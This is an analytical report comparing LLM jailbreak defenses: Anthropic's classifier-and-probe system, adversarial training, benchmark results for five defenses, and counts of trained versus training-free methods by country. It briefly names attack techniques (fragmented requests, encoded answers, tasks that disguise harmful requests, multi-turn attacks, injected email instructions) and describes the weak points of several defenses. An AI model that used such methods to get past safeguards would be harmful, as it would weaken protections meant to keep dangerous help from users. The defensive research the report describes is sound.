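*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) opens with two methods attackers had learned for getting past safeguards. They scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in a code that makes sense only next to the question. A classifier that receives only the prompt, or only the answer, can miss both. Attackers who use these methods get help from a less capable model, however. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, two of the attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%.

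The first fix was an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. The second fix was to screen all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute, and send only the exchanges it flags to one that uses more. The screening classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

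The third change replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's own activations. At each token the probe computes

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is a list of the activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are what the developers fit to data. A high zₜ means the probe rates the exchange as harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe is almost free. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

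A probe this simple needs careful training. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph toward 50%, because half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's error by the exponential of its average score. A position scoring +3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one scoring −4. The probe is therefore penalized very little for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm on a harmless answer.

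In the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

For example, if the probe scored 2 and the classifier scored −3, the combined score would be −0.25, so a low classifier score can outweigh a high probe score. Combining the probe with the classifier works better than combining two external classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

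| System | Attacks | Result | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 4,720 hours of red-teaming | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | More than the later version |
| Later 2025 version | Automated only | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% | 0.38 points more than without it | 23.7% |
| 2026 production system | 1,736 hours of red-teaming | One serious vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | 3.5% of the previous generation's |

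A serious vulnerability here means an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for the best such attack.

The drop in overhead is large and plausible. The new system adds less than 1% if the previous generation's overhead was still near 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but this overstates the improvement. Their own rebuilt version of the old system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of their intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

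The evidence that the new design is more robust comes from very few vulnerabilities. Testers found 13 serious ones in 695,000 attempts on the old design, and one in 198,000 attempts on the new design. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average and, if the finds are independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The new design is probably harder to break, especially since Anthropic had changed the rewards to favor universal attacks and given testers sample questions, but the count alone doesn't prove it. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks in the intermediate two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

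The probe makes Anthropic's system much more similar to the university methods. It is a small linear classifier fitted to the model's activations, as in Root Defense Strategies, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Under a definition based on weight updates, the probe alone would count as training-free, but the whole system would not, because its second stage is a fine-tuned language model.

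Anthropic's probe stands out mostly for its training data. Zeng and colleagues fitted theirs on 200 queries. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of the dataset they had built for their full classifiers, and in their main experiments they used labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time, close to the result for the classifier fine-tuned from Haiku, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Anthropic's probe only helps decide whether to block an exchange, while JBShield and TERM try to steer the model into refusing.

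### Retraining the model against attacks

A guard classifier leaves the main model as vulnerable as before. Adversarial training tries to fix the model itself, and its aim fits in one line:

minimize over θ: the average over requests x of [ max over attacks a of L(θ, a(x), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, a(x) is the same request disguised by an attacker, and y is the refusal the developer wants. The loss L is large when the model is unlikely to produce y. The inner part finds the attack that works best against the current model. The outer part changes the weights to make that attack less effective, and then the search repeats.

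For example, suppose there are only two attacks, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of refusing. A model that refuses the first attack 99% of the time and the second 20% of the time has a worst-case loss of 1.61. A model that refuses the first 70% of the time and the second 60% of the time has a worst-case loss of 0.51. Adversarial training is designed to produce models like the second, because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works.

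Prompt Adversarial Tuning, the Chinese method that fits a 15-token prefix, has much the same structure. It changes only the prefix and keeps the model's weights θ fixed, so it can adjust 15 tokens, while a developer can adjust billions of weights.

No one can compute the formula exactly because there are far too many possible prompts. Developers instead train the model against the attacks they know or can generate, and it may remain weak against all others. A model that refuses every request would also satisfy the formula but be useless, so developers have to include ordinary questions with helpful answers in the training data. Adversarial training is standard practice among developers, but it is flawed, and skilled attackers still regularly get past the safeguards on leading models.

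Anthropic trains its guard classifiers with a looser form of adversarial training, applied to a smaller model. It has a language model invent attacks and keeps adding them to the classifiers' training data, but it doesn't solve for the worst-case attack at each step.

### What other developers do

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses adversarial fine-tuning as a defense against a problem related to jailbreaking. Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, an indirect prompt injection is an attack on the user by an outsider, who hides instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as an email.

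The researchers first tested defenses against fixed attacks and then against adaptive ones, which an attacker rebuilds with the defense in place. They also fine-tuned Gemini on attacks, tested Gemini 2.5 against adaptive attacks, and combined this fine-tuning with other defenses. This is good evidence that Google retrains its models against attacks, but only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Adaptive testing is stricter than the testing in most of the training-free papers, including the one on TERM.

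OpenAI trains some models to reason about safety rules before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Ordinary safety training uses examples to teach a model which requests to refuse. Deliberative alignment also teaches the model to work through the relevant rule in its reasoning, so in principle the model can recognize a disguised request that resembles nothing in its training data.

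OpenAI also runs classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage setup from its 2025 system cards (the safety documents that come with a new model). A fast classifier decides whether an exchange concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the exchanges that do. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of dangerous subjects.

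Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone who runs one can switch off an external filter, and any lasting protection has to be in the weights. For Llama 3, Xu, Hu and colleagues list cleaned pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization as safety measures. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Meta also offers Llama Guard, a guard classifier that others can download and run.

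Xu, Hu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models without adding any defenses. The average attack success rate was 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini, 23% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Among the larger Chinese models, it was 35% on Qwen2.5-Max and about 62% on both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

They hypothesize that deliberative alignment, large-scale red-teaming and layered safeguards explain the strong results. This is hard to test from outside because a closed model may include filters its developer added, so a low attack success rate could come from the weights or from a classifier in front of them. None of the three best models was safe. One attack, which disguises a harmful request as a harmless task, succeeded 69% of the time on o1-mini and 80% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models are now well behind the frontier.

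### Whether the effort pays off

The best outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts attack developers' models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one as on the other. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

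Several hours is still not long for a determined attacker, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The comparison covers only two models and one type of misuse, but it suggests that safeguards can make attacks much harder without making them impossible.

Jailbreaking became harder because companies invested in separate classifiers and extra robustness training for particular risks, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. If the cause were instead that more capable models are better at spotting attacks, every developer would benefit sooner or later. The protection is narrow as a result of this targeted investment. One model resisted requests for biological misuse for about five hours, but its resistance didn't extend to other harmful categories. AISI likewise attributes most of the variation in robustness to company effort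 and resources, as Transformer reports in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices*.

Evidence from industry supports trained safeguards mainly in the areas where companies have concentrated their spending. There is much less industry evidence on the wide mix of harms that university papers usually test.

### What a trained-safeguard program needs

Anthropic's two papers give a fairly concrete picture of what this kind of work requires.

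- **A deployed product.** A false-alarm rate of 0.05% means something only if there is real traffic to measure it on. A product also exposes faults outside the classifier, like the bug that let 128 extra tokens through.
- **Usage data.** Anthropic measured refusals on Claude.ai conversations. It set many of its thresholds on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and its harmless training examples in 2025 came from contractors, so private user data was more important for checking the system than for building it.
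- **Red-teamers.** The 2025 program drew 800 applications and paid $95,000. It also needed staff to screen people, grade reports and give feedback.
- **Labels.** Models wrote most of the training examples, which saves a great deal of human labeling. But somebody has to write the rules, and the developer needs a capable model that will produce harmful text on request.
- **Training compute.** The first classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, robustness improved with bigger classifiers and with more data, so a smaller budget buys a weaker guard.
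- **A serving budget.** A classifier runs on every request for as long as the product exists. The 23.7% overhead of 2025 would be a large bill for a popular service, which explains why so much of the 2026 paper is about reducing it.

A university lab can use WildChat, and prize money of $95,000 is comparable to an ordinary research grant. Traffic from a widely used product and a team that keeps retraining the classifier as attackers adapt are much harder to replace. University groups in China and elsewhere do train smaller defenses, at costs that vary widely.

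### Five defenses side by side

Developers and university researchers rarely test their defenses under the same conditions. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Security Cube, the benchmark that Xu, Hu and colleagues built for their 2026 survey. It tests five defenses against 13 attacks on two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The attacks include gradient-based searches, prompts written by other language models, conversations over several turns, translations, ciphers and fixed templates.

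Self-Reminder is a handwritten safety instruction, and Aligner uses a trained model to rewrite answers. Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard both screen the prompt, but Hidden State Guard does so by classifying the activations that the prompt produces inside a language model. CircuitBreaker fine-tunes the protected model so that the internal states that lead to harmful answers break down before the answer appears.

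The percentages are the relative drop in attack success, averaged here over the 13 attacks with equal weight.

| Defense | Drop on Mistral-7B | Drop on Llama-3-8B | Extra tokens | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 s |
| CircuitBreaker | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 s |

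Self-Reminder, a single handwritten instruction, did better on Llama 3 than a trained guard classifier or retraining the model, but worse on Mistral than every other defense. The figures imply that it cut attack success from an undefended rate of 42% to about 5% on Llama 3, but only from 62% to about 40% on Mistral. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to Mistral's weaker safety training, which fits the earlier results.

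CircuitBreaker performed more evenly across the two models and added almost no overhead in use, since its overhead comes earlier, in fine-tuning. Aligner was weak, and it was slow because it has to rewrite the answer. Llama Guard added little delay but needed 15 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with about 6 for Hidden State Guard. Only Hidden State Guard supports the conclusion by Xu, Hu and colleagues that screening prompts "works best", since Llama Guard did worse than CircuitBreaker on both models.

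Some defenses also failed badly in ways the averages don't show. Llama Guard had no effect on two kinds of machine-written attack against Llama 3. Every defense was weak against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Hidden State Guard reduced the success of these attacks by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama 3, and it was similarly weak against translated prompts.

Hidden State Guard is also the hardest of the five to classify. Xu, Hu and colleagues mark it as requiring fine-tuning, but they use that mark loosely, as they do for JBShield. Like Anthropic's probe, it is one of the methods that read activations and are borderline between trained and training-free. Its classification determines whether the top score goes to trained or training-free defenses.

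None of the five is a production system like Anthropic's. Llama Guard comes from a large developer, but the benchmark used it without retraining it against these attacks or tuning it to one narrow subject. The comparison therefore covers methods at roughly university scale and can't show how much a company gains from its data and red-teamers.

To test usefulness, Xu, Hu and colleagues measured Llama 3's accuracy on logic, arithmetic, probability, calculus, graduate-level math and questions about the NFL, the American football league. Self-Reminder, Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard reduced accuracy little or not at all. CircuitBreaker reduced it slightly, and Aligner reduced it clearly because its rewriting sometimes spoiled correct answers. But these questions don't sound dangerous, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. Some of Self-Reminder's success on Llama 3 may come from the indiscriminate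 caution that Zeng and colleagues found in their own test.

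## Whether training-free work really dominates

A search for training-free jailbreak defenses quickly turns up work from Chinese universities. Researchers at Peking University, Wuhan University, Nanjing University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped develop RAIN, JBShield, TERM and Root Defense Strategies, and a mostly Wuhan-based team wrote the survey of training-free alignment. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta have mostly described safeguards that they trained. This contrast helps explain the popular impression that training-free work dominates Chinese university research on jailbreak defenses.

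These examples came from looking for training-free methods, so they don't show how much other defense work the same universities do.

A survey's categories can add to the impression that training-free work dominates. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), from Henan University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sorts defenses by timing into input-level, output-level and joint defenses. This scheme has no obvious place for defenses that retrain the model, so a reader who relied on it alone might think that defenses always work outside the model.

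### A survey that found the opposite

Xu, Hu and colleagues compare 20 jailbreak defenses in the survey from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Their first conclusion is "White-box fine-tuning-based defenses dominate", though under that heading they call fine-tuning only "one of the most prevalent strategies". They think it is popular because a fine-tuned model can resist many attacks without outside help and adds almost no overhead when it runs. Its drawback is that every new model needs its own fine-tuning.

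The strength of this finding depends on what one counts. Xu, Hu and colleagues classify seven of the 20 defenses as fine-tuning, four as pre-filters, four as post-filters, four as defenses that act during generation, and one as a system prompt. Fine-tuning is therefore the largest category, but it makes up only 35% of the total.

Their separate column on fine-tuning requirements gives a much higher figure, apparently 15 of 20 defenses (75%), because it exempts only erase-and-check, Self-Reminder, SmoothLLM, self-evaluation and AutoDefense. But that column also counts defenses that need only a small fit, such as Prompt Adversarial Tuning and JBShield. Under the rule about model weights, the 20 defenses split evenly.

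Fine-tuning accounts for 35%, 50% or 75% of the same list, depending on the definition. Training-free defenses don't dominate the field on any of these counts. Xu, Hu and colleagues don't sort the defenses by country, so these counts don't show whether training-free defenses dominate in China.

### The 20 defenses by country

The table below is an original count. It takes the list of defenses and the years from Xu, Hu and colleagues and adds institutions, countries and levels of training. The totals are provisional because the institutions come from general knowledge of the papers, not from a check of every title page.

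The table lists each defense under its first author's main institution. The last column uses the four levels of training described at the start of the report. Defenses that fit nothing or "something small" count as training-free.

| Defense | First author's institution | Country and type | What its makers fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (2023) | Peking University | China, university | The protected model |
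| Safe Unlearning (2024) | Tsinghua University | China, university | The protected model |
| Aligner (2024) | Peking University | China, university | A separate model |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning (2024) | Peking University | China, university | Something small |
| JBShield (2025) | Wuhan University | China, university | Something small |
| Hidden State Guard (2024) | Alibaba | China, company | Something small |
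| Self-Reminder (2023) | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Hong Kong, university | Nothing |
| Erase-and-check (2023) | Harvard University | US, university | Nothing |
| SmoothLLM (2023) | University of Pennsylvania | US, university | Nothing |
| AutoDefense (2024) | Oregon State University | US, university | Nothing |
| Perplexity filter (2023) | University of California, Berkeley | US, university | Something small |
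| SafeDecoding (2024) | University of Washington | US, university | A separate model |
| Deep Alignment (2024) | Princeton University | US, university | The protected model |
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs (2024) | Stanford University | US, university | The protected model |
| Llama Guard (2023) | Meta | US, company | A separate model |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Anthropic | US, company | The protected model |
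| CircuitBreaker (2024) | Gray Swan AI | US, company | The protected model |
| Self-evaluation (2024) | National University of Singapore | Singapore, university | Nothing |
| SCoT (2025) | National University of Singapore | Singapore, university | The protected model |
| ABD (2024) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | United Arab Emirates, university | Something small |

Grouping the rows gives these totals.

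| Group | Nothing | Something small | A separate model | The protected model | Training-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese universities | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| US universities | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 7 |
| Universities elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Chinese companies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| US companies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 10 of 20 |

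On this list, the claim that training-free work dominates Chinese university research is false however it is interpreted. Three of the five defenses from mainland Chinese universities involve training (a later section describes them). Mainland universities produced only two of the ten training-free defenses, and the training-free share of their defenses (40%) is lower than that of American universities (57%).

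The claim looks even weaker if small fits count as training. None of the five methods from mainland universities would then be training-free, compared with three of the seven from American universities. Of the five defenses that involve no fitting, only Self-Reminder has a Chinese connection, and its first author was in Hong Kong.

### How little it takes to change the result

None of this shows that American universities favor training-free defenses more than Chinese universities do. Two of the five defenses from mainland universities (40%) and four of the seven from American ones (57%) are training-free. If those six were distributed at random among the 12 defenses, the mainland universities would have two or fewer of them half the time. On the stricter definition, the mainland universities have none and the American ones have three, a split that would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

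Two reasonable reclassifications would also remove the gap, leaving both shares at 50%. The classification of ABD, which limits how far activations can stray, is among the least certain, and counting it as Chinese would raise the mainland universities' share to three of six. CircuitBreaker came from a company with close ties to Carnegie Mellon University, and counting it as university work would lower the American share to four of eight.

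Some methods are also hard to classify by how much training they need. Some researchers class SafeDecoding as only a decoding rule, which would bring the American total of training-free methods to five. Erase-and-check can use an existing model as its safety filter, but its developers also tested a small filter they had fine-tuned. Hidden State Guard would count as trained if its small classifier were considered a helper model.

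The survey's choice of papers affects the result more than any of these cases does. Its list omits RAIN and TERM, two training-free methods whose lead institutions are mainland Chinese universities. Adding both would bring the mainland total to four of seven, the same as the American total. This wouldn't be a fair correction, because it adds two methods chosen for being training-free and no trained ones, but it shows how much two papers can change the result.

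Their list probably favors well-known work, as survey tables usually do. A method that appeared early, came with usable code or served as a baseline for others is more likely to be included than a recent method that few people have tried. Of the 20 defenses, 17 date from 2023 or 2024, two from 2025 and none from 2026. The list therefore can't be used to tell whether Chinese universities have moved toward or away from training-free methods since then.

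In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Connecticut, gathered a larger collection of 272 papers on attacks, defenses, benchmarks and datasets, last updated in May 2026. They labeled the papers by type of study, mechanism and the access an attacker needs. They don't mention labeling by institution or country, so the collection doesn't yet show whether training-free defenses dominate Chinese university research, but it would be a good place to start.

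Giving a method every label that fits, as Hong and colleagues do, would also reduce the trouble with borderline cases. Xu, Hu and colleagues instead assign each method to its dominant mechanism. With multiple labels, SafeDecoding, which fine-tunes a helper model and then changes token probabilities, could appear under both headings. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, but nobody would have to choose a single category for such a defense.

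Even 272 papers might be too few, since some of them cover attacks, benchmarks and datasets rather than defenses. If the true shares were 40% and 57%, a researcher would need about 130 defense papers from each country's universities to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher would also need to search conference proceedings directly, include every defense paper from a given period, and have two people classify each one.

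### How much AI research comes from China

China might also seem to favor training-free defenses simply because it publishes more AI research.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China's share of AI publications in 2025 at 35.91%, compared with 12.01% for the United States and 12.40% for the European Union. China also published more than the United States from 2006 to 2016, but a gap this wide is recent. In 2020 China had 20.63% and the United States 18.48%. China's share then rose every year, reaching 29.58% in 2023 and 33.12% in 2024, while research on jailbreaking language models was developing.

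These figures use fractional counting, which divides each paper among its authors' institutions. A paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France adds four sixths of a paper to the American total and one sixth each to the Chinese and French totals. Without this method, an international paper would count in full for every country involved.

If jailbreak defense papers followed the same pattern and training-free methods were equally common everywhere, Chinese institutions would write about 36% of training-free defense papers and American institutions about 12%. There would be three Chinese papers for every American one, even with no difference in preference between the two countries.

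That would be a large lead but not a majority of the world's training-free papers. If papers from China are r times as likely to be training-free as papers from elsewhere, China's share of training-free work is

0.359 · r / (0.359 · r + 0.641)

With r = 1, this gives 35.9%. It exceeds 50% only when r is greater than 0.641 / 0.359, or about 1.8. So if China's share of defense papers matched its share of AI papers, most training-free defenses would come from China only if Chinese researchers chose training-free methods more than about 1.8 times as often as everyone else.

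The 20 defenses in the survey don't follow the general pattern, however. Based on China's shares for 2023 and 2024, one would expect about six Chinese defenses, and there are six, including Alibaba's. Based on the American share for 2025, one would expect two or three American defenses, but there are ten. Either American researchers are unusually prominent in jailbreak defense, or their papers are unusually likely to be included in surveys. Both could be true, since American universities and companies published many of the early methods that later papers use as baselines.

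Hung found that China's share of high-impact AI publications in 2025 was about 48%, well above its share of publications overall. That figure calls for caution because papers from 2025 had barely had time to collect citations. Still, it doesn't support the idea that Chinese AI research has less influence and would therefore lose its lead in surveys that pick only the most influential papers.

These numbers are hard to apply to jailbreak research because they cover all AI publications, from medical imaging to traffic forecasting. They may also leave out some work on language models, since the database counts a natural language processing paper only if it also tags the paper as AI or machine learning. The 2025 data are provisional, and Hung cites earlier research showing that different ways of searching for AI papers produced substantially different collections. The share for jailbreak defenses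 could be well above or below 36%.

### What Concordia AI found

A count of Chinese safety papers is more relevant here than a count of all AI papers. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety and governance organization, compiled one for the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. The count covers papers and preprints with substantial Chinese authorship from April 2023 to May 2024. Output averaged about six papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 a month for the next six, or roughly 130 in all.

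Alignment was the most common research direction. Research on robustness was also active, but interpretability, which studies how models work internally, was rare. Concordia AI defined alignment as controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial, and robustness as resilience to outside interference.

The alignment and robustness categories describe a paper's purpose, so they don't reliably separate trained methods from training-free ones. Fine-tuning a model to resist jailbreaks could reasonably go in either category, and so could a safety prompt. The alignment examples include several papers on unlearning, which usually involves retraining a model to remove harmful knowledge. They also include a library of safety guidelines that a developer combines with the model's input, which sounds much more like a prompt-level method.

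The robustness examples are even less informative about defenses because they are mainly about finding weaknesses. They cover hidden triggers in agents, adversarial images, harmful requests rewritten as code, and jailbreaks of systems with several agents. Xu, Hu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in jailbreak research as a whole, listing 34 attacks but only 20 defenses. Many Chinese jailbreak papers may therefore propose no defense at all, so a count of all jailbreak papers would not show how common defenses are.

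Concordia AI's list of leading research groups is more useful. A group qualified if it had a researcher among the last two or three authors, who often guided the work, on at least three of the papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The exceptions included Microsoft Research Asia, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and a team at ByteDance.

The list shows where Chinese researchers were publishing on safety in 2023 and 2024. It can miss unpublished work, such as a company training its model to refuse harmful requests. The figures are also out of date. Concordia AI released a new edition with an interactive website on July 14, 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

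### Universities against companies

The usual comparison between Chinese universities and Western companies also mixes up country with type of institution. A university lab and a company that serves a model to millions of people have different budgets, different access to the model and different reasons for defending it, so they would probably build different defenses even in the same country.

Among the 20 defenses, two of the five from mainland Chinese universities are training-free and none of the three from American companies are, which matches the popular view. But four of the seven from American universities are also training-free, a slightly higher share than for the Chinese universities. The small numbers that undermine the comparison between countries also weaken the one between American companies and universities. If the four training-free defenses were spread at random among the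 ten American ones, the companies would have none about 17% of the time.

The examples still show that training-free defense is not a Chinese specialty. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both appeared in 2023, and neither requires its users to train anything.

SmoothLLM, from the University of Pennsylvania, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and the system goes with the majority, so the user gets a refusal if most of the answers are refusals. This works well against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, as gradient-based attacks often do, because changing a few characters can break them.

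If an attack survives the random changes in 20% of copies, it has about a 6% chance of surviving in at least three of five copies, which it needs to win a majority vote. But if it survives in 60% of copies, that chance is about 68%, so voting makes the attack more likely to succeed. An attack in ordinary prose is more likely to survive in most copies, because it still makes sense with a few typos. SmoothLLM also has to generate an answer for every copy.

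Erase-and-check, from Harvard, deletes parts of the prompt and has a safety filter check what remains. In its simplest form, it assumes an attacker has added up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request. It removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to d, and checks each shortened version along with the original. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt.

If the attacker adds no more than d tokens, this procedure is guaranteed to catch the attack whenever the filter would have caught the plain request, because one of the versions must be the original harmful request. Few jailbreak defenses come with a proof, but this one covers only additions of limited length and depends on how well the filter detects harmful requests.

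The number of versions the filter has to check depends on where the attacker might have put the extra tokens. If the attacker could have added up to 20 tokens at the end, it has to check 21 versions. If the attacker could have scattered up to three tokens anywhere in a 30-token prompt, it has to check 4,526. More checks also produce more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would reject 19% of harmless prompts after 21 independent checks. The real figure would probably be lower, since the versions are nearly identical and the filter should often classify them the same way.

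AutoDefense, from Oregon State University, is another American example. It gives several copies of a language model different roles and has them examine an answer together before the user receives it. American universities were therefore also producing training-free defenses when the best-known Chinese ones appeared. Some of the American defenses were more purely training-free than JBShield or Prompt Adversarial Tuning because they fitted nothing.

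Comparing companies with companies also weakens the contrast. Xu, Hu and colleagues list the safety measures disclosed for ten models. Those they list for Chinese models are all forms of training: safety-focused reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Max, and reinforcement learning for a smaller Qwen2.5 model. They found nothing disclosed for Qwen3-235B. Mistral-7B, from a French company, is the only model for which they list only a system prompt.

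One remaining difference between the companies is that Xu, Hu and colleagues list "guardrails" for Llama 3, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but for none of the Chinese models. That could mean the Chinese companies relied less on separate safety filters, or only that they disclosed less about them. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has published a report covering its content screening tools as well as its alignment and red-teaming work, according to issue 20 of *AI Safety in China*. The lack of an entry in the survey is therefore weak evidence that a model had no filter.

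Even a comparison between universities isn't entirely fair, which weakens the objection about universities and companies. Hung cites research showing that American AI researchers have been moving from universities to technology companies, and that the most cited researchers and deep learning specialists are the most likely to go. Some of the Americans best placed to train defenses may therefore do so at companies, often without publishing the details. If fewer of their Chinese counterparts have left universities, these departures would raise the share of training-free work at American universities, and a comparison of universities would hide part of any real difference between the countries.

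## The explanation from compute

A shortage of chips is the obvious explanation for any preference for training-free defenses, because a defense such as a handwritten prompt needs no chips for training. In the strongest form of this argument, a university group has a handful of GPUs (the processors that train and run language models), while a large developer has tens of thousands. The group has too few to retrain a large model every time a new attack appears, so it uses defenses that leave the weights unchanged. US export controls have restricted China's access to the best chips since 2022, and large companies take most of those that still arrive. If this argument is right, Chinese universities should prefer training-free defenses even more than other universities do.

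Researchers who write about these defenses mention the resources that fine-tuning requires. Pan and colleagues, in their survey of training-free alignment, call it "resource-intensive". Xu, Hu and colleagues write that fine-tuning each model separately "demands substantial compute, expertise, and high-quality data". But people who favor a method that needs few resources will naturally stress how many the alternative needs. Pan and colleagues also give two reasons unrelated to compute: fine-tuning can damage what a model knows, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model.

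### GPUs in university labs

University researchers are short of GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. How long researchers can keep the GPUs also matters, so the survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked about it. Four GPUs for a month provide over ten times as much computing as 64 GPUs for an afternoon.

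Access is also very unequal. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while 15 of the 229 people who answered had access to about 86% of the GPUs counted. Some researchers can also use a campus cluster. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, estimates that a typical shared cluster has a few hundred datacenter GPUs and notes that users often face significant delays.

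Four GPUs are also typical of published research. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. These figures are rough because only about one paper in six stated a number. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues could check against the first author's account, 46% reported fewer GPUs than the author had used.

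Hao and colleagues found that papers on pre-training, which builds a model from scratch, used significantly more GPUs than papers on fine-tuning or on running finished models. They found no significant difference between the latter two. If a lack of GPUs kept people from fine-tuning, one would expect fine-tuning papers to use noticeably more of them than papers that only run a model.

Universities outside China are also short of compute, so the shortage alone can't explain something peculiar to China. Chinese universities could be worse off, which might explain it, but there seems to be no survey of their median number of GPUs or the share with a cloud budget. The evidence comes from purchasing records, news reports and the hardware that researchers list in their papers.

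### Chips at Chinese universities

Leading Chinese universities were relying on Nvidia's A100 chip when the US restricted its export in 2022, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail, *Banned US AI chips in high demand at Chinese state institutes* (2022). MERICS, a German institute that studies China, judges that US export restrictions have hurt China's AI hardware more than its talent, data or capital.

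The US loosened its rules somewhat in January 2026, when it began allowing case-by-case sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. The new terms bar military use and cap China's imports at half the number sold to US customers, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Beijing then added its own limits to protect domestic chipmakers. It reportedly told some technology companies that it would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) gives university research labs as the example, so Chinese policy favored universities on paper.

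In practice, companies place the large orders. The US cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, though Nvidia had delivered none by May. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, and that each company's allowance was up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Large technology firms are also increasingly buying Nvidia's newer B300 directly, which concentrates demand, according to a Chinese press report summarized in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).

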